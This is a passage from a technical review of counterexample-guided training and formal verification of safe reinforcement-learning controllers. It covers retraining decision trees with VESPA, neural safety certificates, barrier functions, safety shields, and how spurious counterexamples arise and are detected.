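For the robot that hits the wall when it starts 5.5 to 6 metres away, the violating states are distances from −0.5 to 0 metres. One step earlier, the robot is 1.5 to 2 metres from the wall, where it moves forward but could have stopped. Starting an episode there lets the robot immediately practise the decision it gets wrong.

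The distribution of start states is

D_mix = (1 − p) · D₀ + (p / m) · Σ U(bᵢ)

where D₀ is the normal distribution of start states, m is the number of counterexample regions, and U(bᵢ) picks a state from region bᵢ with every state equally likely. König and colleagues set p to 0.5, so about half the episodes start in a counterexample region. Every region has the same chance, however small it is, so a failure in a tiny region gets as much practice as one in a large region. The other half of the episodes prevent the tree from forgetting how to behave in normal situations. An episode that starts partway through the horizon runs only for the steps that remain.

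VESPA starts the agent in a region containing states that are unsafe under the current policy, so that it can learn what else it could do there. It does this instead of treating a counterexample as a reason to avoid a state. Each round extracts new regions from the tree that the program has kept, which also avoids outdated labels.

Tracing back too few steps can start the agent in a state where failure is unavoidable, as with the cart. Tracing back too many may let the agent take a different course and never meet the difficult situation. König and colleagues tried 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps on a separate set of trees and chose 10.

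### Results with and without counterexample starts

König and colleagues compared VESPA with a baseline loop that differs only in starting every episode in the normal region (p = 0). Both use the same verifier, the same rule for keeping a new tree and the same penalty of −100 for the first unsafe state on CartPole, so the comparison isolates the effect of the start states.

For CartPole, each method had 48 runs of up to 11 rounds. The runs used 12 trained trees, each in a pruned and an unpruned version with identical behaviour, and two random seeds. The table gives the average number of steps proved safe and the average return. The last column counts the pairs of runs in which one method was clearly ahead of the other.

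| Rounds | Steps proved, VESPA | Steps proved, baseline | Return, VESPA | Return, baseline | VESPA ahead / behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 496 | 496 | – |
| 1 | 79.0 | 70.7 | 459 | 487 | 18 / 6 |
| 2 | 85.1 | 74.5 | 445 | 473 | 24 / 7 |
| 3 | 86.2 | 76.9 | 436 | 467 | 26 / 5 |
| 6 | 91.5 | 81.7 | 426 | 474 | 20 / 3 |
| 11 | 92.7 | 85.2 | 423 | 477 | 14 / 2 |

VESPA reached in two rounds the depth that took the baseline ten. If the two methods were equally good and the pairs were independent, a split as uneven as 26 to 5 would occur about once in 5,000 experiments. The pairs are not independent, since they come from only 12 trees, but the advantage in the early rounds is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

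The averages after the first round are lower limits, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs and 26 of the 48 baseline runs. Each time, the program recorded the steps proved so far and stopped the run. The verifier did not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps. The number of pairs with VESPA ahead fell from 26 to 14, mainly because two runs that both ran out of memory cannot be ranked.

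König and colleagues used only trees for which the verifier found a violation before it reached its memory limit, which excluded 13 of the trees they had trained. The results may not carry over to trees that are harder to verify.

The loss of return is serious because, on CartPole, a return below 500 means that the pole fell or the cart left the track before step 500. The average return under VESPA fell from 496 to 423, so the retrained trees failed more often in full-length episodes, even though the verifier could prove more of their early steps safe. König and colleagues suggest that a likely reason is that fine-tuning episodes end at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. This cannot explain the whole loss, because the baseline's episodes also ended at step 200 and its return fell only to 477. Episodes that start in a counterexample region are even shorter and consist largely of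 emergencies, which may give the tree less practice in balancing the pole for a long time. The median return was 492 for VESPA and 500 for the baseline, so a minority of trees account for most of the loss.

In the second task, MountainCarContinuous, a car in a valley must swing back and forth until it has enough speed to reach the top of the right-hand hill. It must arrive within 200 steps from every possible start position. A failure here is a late arrival and harms nothing. The verifier divides the range of start positions into 16,384 intervals and checks each one. Because the decisive mistake may come early, the program traces failures all the way back to the start. Half of the episodes then begin at start positions for which the proof has failed. The program keeps a new tree only if the verifier proves it for every interval or for a larger share of intervals than before.

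| Rounds | Start intervals proved, VESPA | Start intervals proved, baseline | Fully proved runs, VESPA | Fully proved runs, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 85.9% | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 94.5% | 92.8% | 36 | 23 |
| 3 | 98.0% | 96.5% | 45 | 32 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 53 | 46 |

Earlier proofs for this task covered only 15 to 30 per cent of the start positions. The return rose from 84 to 92 with both methods, so the proofs did not reduce it. Memory was not a limit, and a typical check took 23 seconds, compared with three minutes on CartPole.

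The final difference of 53 successes to 46 could be due to chance. Both methods succeeded in 42 of the 60 pairs, only VESPA in 11, only the baseline in 4, and neither in 3. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12 per cent of the time. The difference came almost entirely from the unpruned trees, where VESPA succeeded in 27 of 30 runs and the baseline in 21. With pruned trees, which behave identically to the unpruned ones before fine-tuning, the counts were 26 and 25.

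### How much the counterexamples add

The baseline achieved much of VESPA's improvement without training on any counterexample regions. On CartPole, it gained 6.9 proved steps in the first round, 45 per cent of VESPA's 15.2. After 11 rounds it had gained 21.4, 74 per cent of VESPA's 28.9, but this final comparison is uncertain because the memory limit cut short more of VESPA's runs than the baseline's. On MountainCarContinuous, the baseline's gain in proved start intervals matched VESPA's almost exactly.

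A likely reason is that the baseline also uses the verifier, to check each new tree. Each round of fine-tuning produces a slightly different tree, and the verifier rejects it if it can be proved safe for fewer steps. Under this rule, even random changes would improve the tree, given enough rounds. On CartPole, the −100 penalty and the shorter episodes also favour safe behaviour in the early steps, with or without counterexamples.

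The clearest benefit of the counterexample starts is therefore speed. On MountainCarContinuous, VESPA used 150 rounds in total and the baseline used 193, counting five rounds for each run that ended without a proof. On CartPole, VESPA needed about eight fewer rounds to reach the same average depth. At three minutes per check, that saves only about 24 minutes of verification, but the saving would matter more for systems where a check takes hours. The baseline also checks every new tree, so the comparison does not show how much worse a loop without a verifier would be.

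The experiments also don't compare the verifier's counterexamples with failures found using less computation. A falsifier could run the policy from many start states, and the same fine-tuning procedure could then train on those that fail. Random sampling of 100 million start states found real failures in 20 of 21 other CartPole trees that König and colleagues examined. Many of the useful start states might therefore be found without a verifier, which would be needed only for the final proof. However, evidence from a related task suggests that the source of the failures does matter. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, a loop that located unsafe regions systematically needed fewer rounds to reach a verified certificate than one that collected counterexamples by uniform sampling.

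## Learning a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones

The proofs in the previous section cover a fixed number of steps, whereas a certificate covers all future steps and a verifier can confirm it by checking only one step ahead. The certificate is a function V that gives every state a number. The states with V ≤ 0 form the certified region, and an agent that starts there and follows a given controller never leaves the region or violates the safety requirement. For the cart, the stopping-distance formula gives the certificate V(d, v) = v(v − 1)/2 − d, which is 0 or less exactly where a cart that always brakes can stop before the wall. Few systems have such a formula, so researchers train a neural network as V and use counterexamples to correct it.

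### The two conditions

Let f(x) be the next state when the controller acts in state x, and let h(x) be a function that is above 0 exactly in the violating states. V is a certificate if two conditions hold for every state x:

1. **Constraint satisfaction.** If V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
2. **Forward invariance.** If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition ensures that no state in the region is a violation. The second keeps the agent in the region for one step, and therefore for every later step.

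Suppose a balancing robot must keep its lean x at or below 4 degrees, so h(x) = x − 4. At each step the lean grows by half, and the motors then take off up to 1 degree. A stand catches the robot at 5 degrees. The controller always corrects as much as it can, so the next lean is 1.5x − 1, but never below 0 or above 5. A robot that leans 2 degrees stays at 2. With a smaller lean it straightens up, and with a larger one it falls. From 2.2 degrees, the lean goes to 2.3, 2.45, 2.68, 3.01, 3.52 and 4.28.

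| Candidate | Region | Constraint satisfaction | Forward invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = x − 4.5 | 0 to 4.5 | fails at 4.2, a violating state | fails at 4, which leads to 5 |
| V = x − 3 | 0 to 3 | holds | fails at 2.8, which leads to 3.2 |
| V = x − 1.8 | 0 to 1.8 | holds | holds, since even 1.8 leads to 1.7 |

A function that is positive everywhere also meets both conditions, because its region is empty. Researchers therefore also report the certified share, the fraction of states safe under the controller that lie in the region. For V = x − 1.8 the share is 90 per cent, because the robot is safe from 0 to 2 degrees and the region contains the safe states from 0 to 1.8 degrees.

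A counterexample to constraint satisfaction gives a definite label. For example, 4.2 degrees is a violation, so V must be above 0 there. A counterexample to forward invariance only shows that the values of V at two successive states are inconsistent, not which one is wrong. At 2.8 degrees, the right correction is to raise V, because the robot will fall. But if a badly trained V is negative at 1.3 degrees and positive at 0.95 degrees, the state that follows, the right correction is to lower V at 0.95 degrees, because both states are safe.

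### Training, searching and checking

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train V in three stages. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, the theory behind their method, defines V(x) as the highest value that h reaches on the whole run from x. This function satisfies

V(x) = max{ h(x), V(f(x)) }

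and its region contains every state from which the controller stays safe. In the first stage, the network learns from random states to make the two sides of this equation agree. Training on the equation as it stands often fails to converge, so the method uses a version with a discount factor γ:

V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ max{ h(x), V(f(x)) }

Discounting gives less weight to violations further in the future, so the region is too large even if the network fits the equation perfectly. With γ = 0.9, the value Yang and colleagues use, the robot's V is about −0.16 at 2.2 degrees and +0.03 at 2.3 degrees. The region therefore includes 2.2 degrees, but a robot starting there falls six steps later, so this state is a counterexample to forward invariance.

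The second stage uses gradient ascent to search for such states from 1,000 starting points at a time. It moves each point towards a larger violation while keeping it inside the region. Near the region's edge, the direction of steepest increase usually points straight out, so a simple search gets stuck there. Yang and colleagues turn the search direction to run along the edge, where the remaining counterexamples lie. The program stores the counterexamples and trains on them with two losses. For a constraint counterexample, the loss is −V(x), which pushes V(x) up. For an invariance counterexample, it is V(f(x)) − V(x), which shrinks the gap between the two values.

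Training on counterexamples alone made the region shrink severely and sometimes vanish. One likely reason is that the second loss controls only the difference between two values, so both may rise. A valid region stays valid if it gains a non-violating state whose next state is already inside. For example, a region from 0 to 1.8 degrees can gain 1.85, which leads to 1.775. To counter the shrinkage, the program samples random states and lowers V at those that enter the region in one step.

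When the gradient search has found no counterexamples for a set number of rounds, the third stage calls a verifier, which uses the mixed-integer encoding described earlier. The verifier looks for a state with V(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) ≥ 0, then for one with V(x) ≤ 0 and V(f(x)) ≥ 0. If neither exists, V is a certificate. Otherwise the program adds the state it found to the stored counterexamples and returns to the second stage. The gradient search comes first because a newly trained network has many counterexamples and each verifier call returns only one.

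The method produced a certificate on all nine test tasks, which have two to six state variables. The certified share ranged from 40.3 to 96.2 per cent, and the six-variable robot arm needed 15 verifier calls. Yang and colleagues do not guarantee success on other tasks. The search may keep finding counterexamples that training cannot remove, or it may find none while the verifier still does. The verifier may also run out of time, or the region may disappear.

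One test compared the verified network with an unverified value network that other researchers had used as a safety filter on a real robot dog. In simulation, the unverified network gave a negative value, meaning safe, to a start state from which the robot went on to hit an obstacle. The verified network gave positive values, meaning unsafe, along the whole run.

### What the verifier has to decide

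Many verifiers work on boxes of states, but the conditions apply only inside the region, which can have any shape. Li and colleagues handle this by rewriting the "if" as an "or", so that forward invariance requires V(x) > 0 or V(f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in the box. A piece of the box passes once the bounds prove either inequality. For V = x − 1.8, states up to 1.8 degrees satisfy the second inequality and the others satisfy the first. Requiring V(f(x)) ≤ 0 everywhere in the box would reject this valid certificate, because a lean of 3 degrees leads to 3.5.

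Checks for continuous-time systems are harder because they need the gradient of V, which jumps at the kinks in a ReLU network. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that earlier checks for such networks could prove a certificate valid but not invalid, so a failed check gave the learner no counterexample. They give an exact condition, which requires that the system not move outwards in any linear piece of the network crossed by the edge of the region that V marks as safe. A state that violates this condition is a real counterexample.

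*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact solving with linear bounds on the network and its slope to verify larger networks than exact solvers can. The conditions it checks are only sufficient, so a candidate barrier function that fails them may still be valid.

### Filing each counterexample

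Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, sort counterexamples by the condition they break. A control barrier function is a certificate that does not fix the controller: in every state of the region, at least one permitted action must keep the agent inside. "Robust" means that this must hold despite disturbances of up to a size w. With the sign convention used here (theirs is the reverse), some action u must satisfy

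V(f(x, u)) ≤ (1 − c) V(x) − L w

where L limits how steeply V can change and c, between 0 and 1, limits how fast the agent may approach the edge. With c = 1, the next state must be inside the region by a margin of L w. If gusts can add up to 0.1 degrees to the robot's lean, V = x − 1.8 just passes, because 1.8 leads to 1.7 before the gust and to at most 1.8 after it.

Training uses a set of unsafe samples, which are violating states, and a set of safe samples, which are called safe only because they are not themselves violations. If the verifier finds a violating state inside the region, that state is added to the unsafe samples, where training must make V positive. If it finds a state from which no action meets the inequality, that state is added to the safe samples.

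The loss on the safe samples leaves open whether a state belongs in the region. If V currently places the state inside, the inequality must hold there. If V places it outside, the loss penalises V when the inequality does hold, because the state could then join the region. For example, if the verifier returns 2.8 degrees for V = x − 3, training has to move the edge below 2.8, because the inequality cannot hold at that state. At 1.7 degrees, with the edge at 1.6, c = 1 and no gusts, the inequality holds because a full correction leads to 1.55, so the loss pushes the edge outwards. Earlier methods fixed in advance a set of states on which the condition had to hold, so they had to guess which states belonged in the region.

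The verifier runs only after training has reduced the loss to zero on every sample. It checks whether any permitted action works, regardless of the controller used in training. For each box of states, it picks the best action for the middle point, checks whether that action works throughout the box, and divides the box if not. If the check still fails at a minimum box size, it returns the middle point as a possible counterexample, so it can reject a valid function but never accept an invalid one. On a laptop, the loop of training and verification took about 8 minutes for a system with two state variables and disturbances, and about 12 minutes for a cart and pole. Verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

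### Samples from whole failing regions

A gradient search covers only states near its starting points. If it misses the remaining counterexamples, the program calls the verifier too early, gets one counterexample back, trains on it and starts again. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, published in October 2026, replaces the gradient search in Yang and colleagues' pipeline with a map of the failing regions.

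A program draws the map by labeling random states according to whether they break either condition under the current V, then building boxes from decision trees as RF-ProVe does. With high confidence, the boxes cover a chosen fraction of all failing states. The program then samples many states from the boxes and tests each one on V, f and h before training on it. Valid states inside a box only waste samples, but a failing region outside the boxes gets no training.

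The program redraws the map at regular intervals, since V keeps changing. If the boxes yield too few counterexamples, it tries small changes to known ones. Once it has found no new counterexamples for a set number of rounds, it calls the same verifier as before, so the final proof doesn't depend on the map.

The experiments covered four tasks from Yang and colleagues and a new one, RoboRacer, in which a model car must stay within a corridor. All V networks had two layers of 32 ReLUs. The figures are averages over three runs.

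| Task | State variables | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, enumeration | Total time, gradient search | Total time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.94% | 97.39% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.26% | 94.59% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| RoboRacer | 4 | no certificate | 61.62% | timeout | 1,729 s |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 45.94% | 45.02% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
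| Robot Arm | 6 | 49.02% | 69.87% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The certified share improved clearly only on Robot Arm, where the gap of 21 percentage points is far larger than the variation between runs. On Pendulum, Unicycle and Cart Pole, the differences are about as large as that variation or smaller. Cart Pole's failing regions are curved, and boxes with straight sides fit them poorly, so many of the samples drawn were useless.

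The total time fell by half on Pendulum and by more than three quarters on the other three tasks that both methods solved. These averages are uncertain. For gradient search on Robot Arm, the standard deviation was 10,340 seconds, more than the average. The researchers also tuned both methods for a large certified share and few verifier calls, not for speed. In the original experiments of Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning and the final check took between 35 seconds and 14 minutes on the same four tasks, faster than either column, although the computers differed and the times may not include the same steps. Those runs certified a smaller share, for example 40.3 per cent on Robot Arm.

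Another experiment compared using the map to choose candidate states with sampling them at random, keeping the updates and verifier schedule the same. On Pendulum, training took 1,563 iterations on average with the map and 1,934 with random sampling. On Robot Arm, the map led to a certificate after 2,129 iterations, while random sampling produced none within 5,000. With six state variables, random samples rarely hit the last counterexamples.

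Enumeration also needed fewer iterations than gradient search with a larger V network of 64 ReLUs per layer, taking 496 iterations on Pendulum compared with 965. Nobody has tested this on a harder task.

### Filtering a learner's actions

A certificate can serve as a shield for any policy, including one that is still learning. The filter in *Enumeration-Guided Training* predicts the next state for the proposed action u and applies this rule:

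use u if V(f(x, u)) ≤ 0; otherwise use the backup controller's action

The backup is the controller for which the verifier proved forward invariance. Suppose the robot leans 1.5 degrees, the certificate V = x − 1.8 certifies leans of up to 1.8 degrees, and the backup corrects by a full degree. If the learner proposes a correction of 0.5 degrees, the next lean is 1.75 degrees and the filter allows the action. If the learner proposes no correction, the lean would grow to 2.25 degrees, so the filter substitutes the backup and the lean falls to 1.25 degrees. The filter would also reject an action that leads to 1.9 degrees, although the robot could recover from there. Certifying a larger share of the recoverable states therefore gives the learner more freedom.

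The mixed-integer verifier needs piecewise linear functions, so wherever the true dynamics are curved, it checks a neural network trained to imitate them. The proof that the filtered agent stays in the region forever assumes that this network exactly matches the real system under the backup controller throughout the region, which is seldom true of real systems. Yang and colleagues likewise treat their results as applying to the approximated systems.

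In this filter, model errors matter only when the backup takes over, because the check on the learner's action uses the known dynamics. A margin can account for these errors if their size has a proven limit. At 1.8 degrees, the predicted next lean is 1.7. If the prediction can be wrong by at most 0.05 degrees, the robot stays in the region, but if it can be wrong by 0.15, the lean may reach 1.85 and the proof fails. A smaller region, up to 1.7 degrees, would be valid again, since the next lean from 1.7 is at most 1.55 + 0.15 = 1.7. The mathematics is the same as for gusts in robust barrier functions. But a limit estimated from test data does not cover states where nobody measured the error. The October experiments did not include a margin for model errors.

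In five simulated race-car runs with random obstacles, sensor disturbances and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, the car collided every time under the ordinary controller and four times under the backup controller alone. With the filter, it had no collisions, and the filter intervened in 58 per cent of steps on average. On a real track that it had not driven before, the car, using the filter, steered around six obstacles.

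The certificate covers only runs that start inside the region and match the model, so the backup's four collisions do not contradict it. The corridor's width is constant in the model, but a real corridor narrows when an obstacle comes up, which can leave the car outside the region without any action by the car. The filter then brakes, and the certificate does not cover braking. Five runs are also a small sample. A filter that let the car collide in 45 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of five runs without a collision.

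### Building the proof into the loss

The loops described so far train V on single states and then check it on all of them. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train on whole sets of states, so that a loss of zero is itself a proof. They work in continuous time, where a barrier certificate B must meet three conditions:

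1. B is above 0 in all unsafe states.
2. B is 0 or less in all initial states.
3. Wherever B = 0, the system's motion makes B decrease.

A run that starts with B ≤ 0 can then never cross into the unsafe states. For each condition, the program passes a set of states through the network as a zonotope, the slanted shape mentioned earlier, and gets guaranteed bounds on the output. The loss penalises the worst bound instead of the worst sample. For example, the loss for the unsafe states is max(0, ε − lowest bound of B), where ε is a small positive number. When this loss reaches zero, the lowest bound is positive, so B is positive in every unsafe state.

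The third condition is the hardest because the set where B = 0 changes with every training step. After each step, the program encloses the set again by dividing the state space and discarding the pieces that cannot contain a zero. Suppose the robot's lean, x, changes at a rate of 0.5x − 1 degrees per second and B = x − 1.8. If the enclosure of the zero point runs from 1.6 to 2 degrees, the rate there lies between −0.2 and 0. The upper bound isn't negative, so the loss stays above zero even though B is valid. Narrowing the enclosure to between 1.7 and 1.9 degrees lowers the upper bound to −0.05, and the loss can reach zero.

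Kranzlmüller and colleagues used set-based training to find a certificate in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables. The average time per benchmark ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, was slower on nine benchmarks and faster on four. On a linear system with eight state variables, FOSSIL took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80 per cent of runs, while set-based training took 1.0 second. On a system with an exponential term, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19 seconds.

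The perfect success rate depends on choosing suitable settings for each benchmark. On the exponential system, success ranged from 0 to 90 per cent as the network and the fineness of the enclosure varied. It is also hard to tell why a run ended with a loss above zero, because the network may be too simple, the enclosure too coarse or the system unsafe. A loop with an exact verifier returns a state at which the candidate really fails, so the engineer knows where to look.

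No experiment has compared set-based training with the methods of Yang and colleagues or with enumeration on the same tasks, and their aims differ. In the 13 benchmarks, the task is to determine whether a system without a learned controller can get from given initial states to given unsafe ones. Any function that separates the two sets of states is enough, and the loss has no term that enlarges the region the function marks as safe. A filter for a learning agent needs this region to be large, because the agent can explore freely only inside it.

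## When a counterexample marks a safe state as unsafe

A verifier can report a failure from a state in which the agent is safe. This can happen when the computed sets include states that never occur, when the model groups real states too coarsely or describes the environment incorrectly, or when the requirement forbids harmless behaviour. A learner that treats the state as unsafe then avoids it unnecessarily.

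### Sets that include impossible states

Suppose the cart from the earlier examples is in state (8, 3), (9, 4) or any state on the straight line between them, such as (8.5, 3.5). It must stay at least 4.5 metres from the wall, and it coasts for one step. Its next distance from the wall is d − v, which is 5 metres for all of these states, so the cart meets the requirement.

A box over the same states keeps only two separate ranges, d from 8 to 9 and v from 3 to 4. The next distance then lies between 8 − 4 = 4 and 9 − 3 = 6 metres, and the verifier raises an alarm because 4 is below 4.5. The 4 comes from (8, 4), a corner of the box that the cart never occupies. A zonotope avoids the alarm by describing both quantities with one shared number t between −1 and 1:

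d = 8.5 + 0.5t,  v = 3.5 + 0.5t

In d − v the t cancels, which leaves exactly 5.

Smaller boxes also work if the verifier splits the line instead of the original box and puts a box around each half. The box around the lower half has d from 8 to 8.5 and v from 3 to 3.5, so the next distance is between 4.5 and 5.5 metres. The box around the upper half gives the same range, and both pass. Cutting the original box into quarters fails because one quarter still contains (8, 4).

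König and colleagues measured how often such errors affected VESPA, their method for retraining decision trees. On MountainCarContinuous, where they used zonotopes, they divided the start positions into 1,024 intervals for each of six policies and simulated 1,024 episodes from each interval. The verifier could not prove 2,737 intervals safe, and in 2,698 of these (98.6 per cent) the car arrived too late in at least one episode. At most 39 alarms were therefore false, and sampling may have missed real failures in some of those. But one late arrival was enough for an interval to count as a real failure, so most starts in an unproved interval could still be safe.

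On CartPole, they compared 18,581 computed boxes with the smallest box around the true next states. The median excess was at most 0.02 per cent of the width in every dimension. The excess accumulated over many steps, because when a box slightly overlaps a neighbouring region of the tree, the verifier also has to follow the overlapping piece under a different action.

This measurement leaves out the error in the cart example because it covers only how accurately the verifier moves each box forward, including any impossible corners. For the cart, the excess would be zero, since the full box really does lead to distances from 4 to 6 metres. Another of their tests measures the total effect. For 18 CartPole policies, they took the part of the start region that led to the first reported violation, cut it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, every small box was safe beyond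 the step at which the verifier had reported the violation. Those 16 alarms were false at that step, although a real violation may follow later.

### Groups that mix different states

An abstraction can join pieces of different runs into one that never happens, as with the traffic light that seemed to stay on "go" forever. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) describes another source of error when a neural network picks the actions. The environment may permit every step of a trace even though the policy would not choose those steps.

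For example, suppose the cart starts at (12, 4) and the policy brakes from 8 metres on. The model groups (8, 4) with (9, 4), and (4, 4) with (5, 4). The cart coasts from (12, 4) into the first group. In the model, it can then coast into the second group, because the policy coasts at (9, 4) and reaches (5, 4). A crash follows from there, so the verifier reports a failure. In reality, the cart arrives at (8, 4), brakes and stops in time.

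A program can find the faulty group by working backward from the crash. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes this method for a trace through grouped states. Both states in the second group lead to a crash, but only (9, 4) leads into that group under the policy, and the start does not lead to (9, 4). The program therefore separates (8, 4) from (9, 4), which removes the false trace.

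### Testing a counterexample by replay

Some verifiers check a simplified network whose output is never lower than the original's. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) defines a counterexample as spurious if it breaks the output limit on the simplified network but not on the original. For example, with an upper limit of 2, an input that gives 2.3 on the simplified network and 1.8 on the original is spurious. For a single decision, running the original network once on the input is enough to check this.

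To check a counterexample trace, a program puts the concrete system in the trace's start state and lets the policy choose every action. If the failure occurs, the counterexample is real and the learner can use it. If not, the program refines the model, as in Clarke and colleagues' method. The policy has to choose the actions afresh because repeating the recorded ones would make the cart coast twice from (12, 4) and crash, which would wrongly confirm the counterexample.

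The test needs a known transition rule or a simulator that can start in any chosen state. On a physical machine, replaying a real counterexample would cause the accident that the learner is supposed to avoid.

A single harmless replay is enough to reject a counterexample trace only when the start state is fixed and nothing happens by chance. *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* (2018) calls an abstract failing run spurious only if no concrete run corresponds to it. If the counterexample is a region, a program can divide it until each part is either proved safe or has a confirmed failure. If other drivers or random events affect the outcome, the replay has to cover everything the drivers might do and every random event that might occur.

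In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a rule for following another car on a motorway keeps the car safe, however long the trip. They then searched for all inputs on which a neural controller broke the rule. They simulated one input from each failing region, first in the simulator's ordinary traffic and then with a front car that braked hard.

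| Controller | Failing regions | Crashes in ordinary traffic | Crashes when the front car brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 14,917 | 538 (3.6%) | 3,593 (24%) |
| Retrained network | 11,059 | 4,852 (44%) | 8,713 (79%) |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the check of the retrained network covered up to five cars instead of two. Replaying the first network's counterexamples only in ordinary traffic would have dismissed more than 3,000 that lead to a crash when the front car brakes. Drivers in the simulator seldom brake hard, which also helps explain why the network had not learned to expect it. The retrained network had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary test runs with a braking front car, yet thousands of its counterexamples were real.

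### When the model or the simulator is wrong

Replaying a counterexample in the simulator cannot reveal an error that the verifier and the simulator share. If both model braking as slowing the cart by 1 per step, but the real brakes slow it by 2, both will show a crash from (4, 4) even though the real cart can stop.

When the proof and the simulator disagree, an engineer has to find out which is wrong. Prebet and colleagues found 181 cases in ordinary traffic, and 40 with a braking front car, in which the controlled car crashed despite braking as hard as it could. Their proof ruled this out. The simulator caused these crashes because it moves the cars forward in short time steps. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs exactly 40 metres to stop. A simulator that updates the car's position ten times a second, using the speed at the start of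 each interval, gives 41 metres. With 100 updates a second, it gives 40.1 metres. The false crashes disappeared with shorter steps, while nearly all the crashes that the network caused remained.

The simulator's "brake" action also differed from the written description. It lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 sped up towards the new target of 15. Any label for "brake" based on the written description would have been unreliable in this simulator. Prebet and colleagues trained new networks that controlled the brakes directly. They treated the written specification as correct, but acknowledge that in other projects the model may be at fault.

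Tests with real equipment can settle such disputes. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used simulation to choose test cases and ran them with a real vehicle on a test track, which let them assess the gap between simulation and reality.

An agent that has only a learned model cannot replay a counterexample against independent transition rules, but it can compare the model with its recorded runs. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) uses a statistical test to decide whether a counterexample is spurious. If it is, the method looks for the transition whose probability in the model differs most from its frequency in the recorded runs, and refines the model there.

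The test needs enough visits to be reliable. Suppose the model gives a dangerous transition a probability of 0.3, but the transition has never occurred in the records. If the model were right, the chance of not seeing the transition in 20 visits would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the model is probably wrong. With only 5 visits, the chance would be 17 per cent, which is too high to settle whether the alarm is false.

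### A requirement that is too strict

Replaying a counterexample doesn't reveal that a requirement is badly written, because the agent still breaks it. Someone has to notice that the requirement forbids acceptable behaviour. One way to check is to apply it to runs that a competent controller has already completed.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested rules of this kind on a simulated lunar lander. A supervisor stopped the lander when its vertical speed entered a forbidden range, which in some versions overlapped with speeds that an expert pilot used. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped did so by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. Another agent, also trained to favour actions similar to those of an earlier, imperfect policy, learned to land. It descended more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled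 back for a second attempt. In this case, the strict rule did not make the task impossible, but the agent needed information about the task from another source.

### What false alarms cost

If a shield bans an action because of a false alarm, the agent loses that action. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that errors in a shield can remove safe actions that the best policy uses. The error can also persist, because the agent rarely tries a banned action.

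*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* contains an extreme case. In a task where the agent had to walk around a predator, one version of the shield used a single estimate for each transition probability. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent almost never left the area around its start, probably because the estimate treats every possible next state as if it had already occurred nine times. If an untried action can lead either to a safe cell or to the predator, its estimated risk is 9/18, or 50 per cent. After n safe attempts the estimate is 9/(18 + n), so it takes 162 safe attempts to reach 5 per cent. An agent with four actions that picks at random in 5 per cent of its steps tries a given blocked action about once in 80 visits to a state, so it would need about 13,000 visits to make those attempts.

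Marking a safe state as unsafe usually lowers reward without reducing safety. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator labels segments of runs, and a program infers which states are unsafe. The program wrongly marks a safe state if it occurs more often in segments labelled unsafe than in segments labelled safe. Coasting at (12, 4) would be marked unsafe if it appeared in 30 crashing segments and 10 safe ones. Any policy that is safe under the inferred labels is also safe under the true ones, assuming that the agent can satisfy the inferred labels. However, a cautious shield can keep an agent on a risky route by blocking safer routes that the agent has not explored, as in the aircraft task in the section on shields.

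No published experiment appears to have varied the share of spurious counterexamples from a verifier and measured the effect on learning. The closest evidence comes from Pronovost and colleagues, who added random false stops to the supervisor's justified ones. The table shows the share of successful test runs for the two methods described above.

| Chance of a false stop in an episode | Avoids stops and stays close to an earlier policy | Only avoids stops |
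|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 0.61 | 0.59 |

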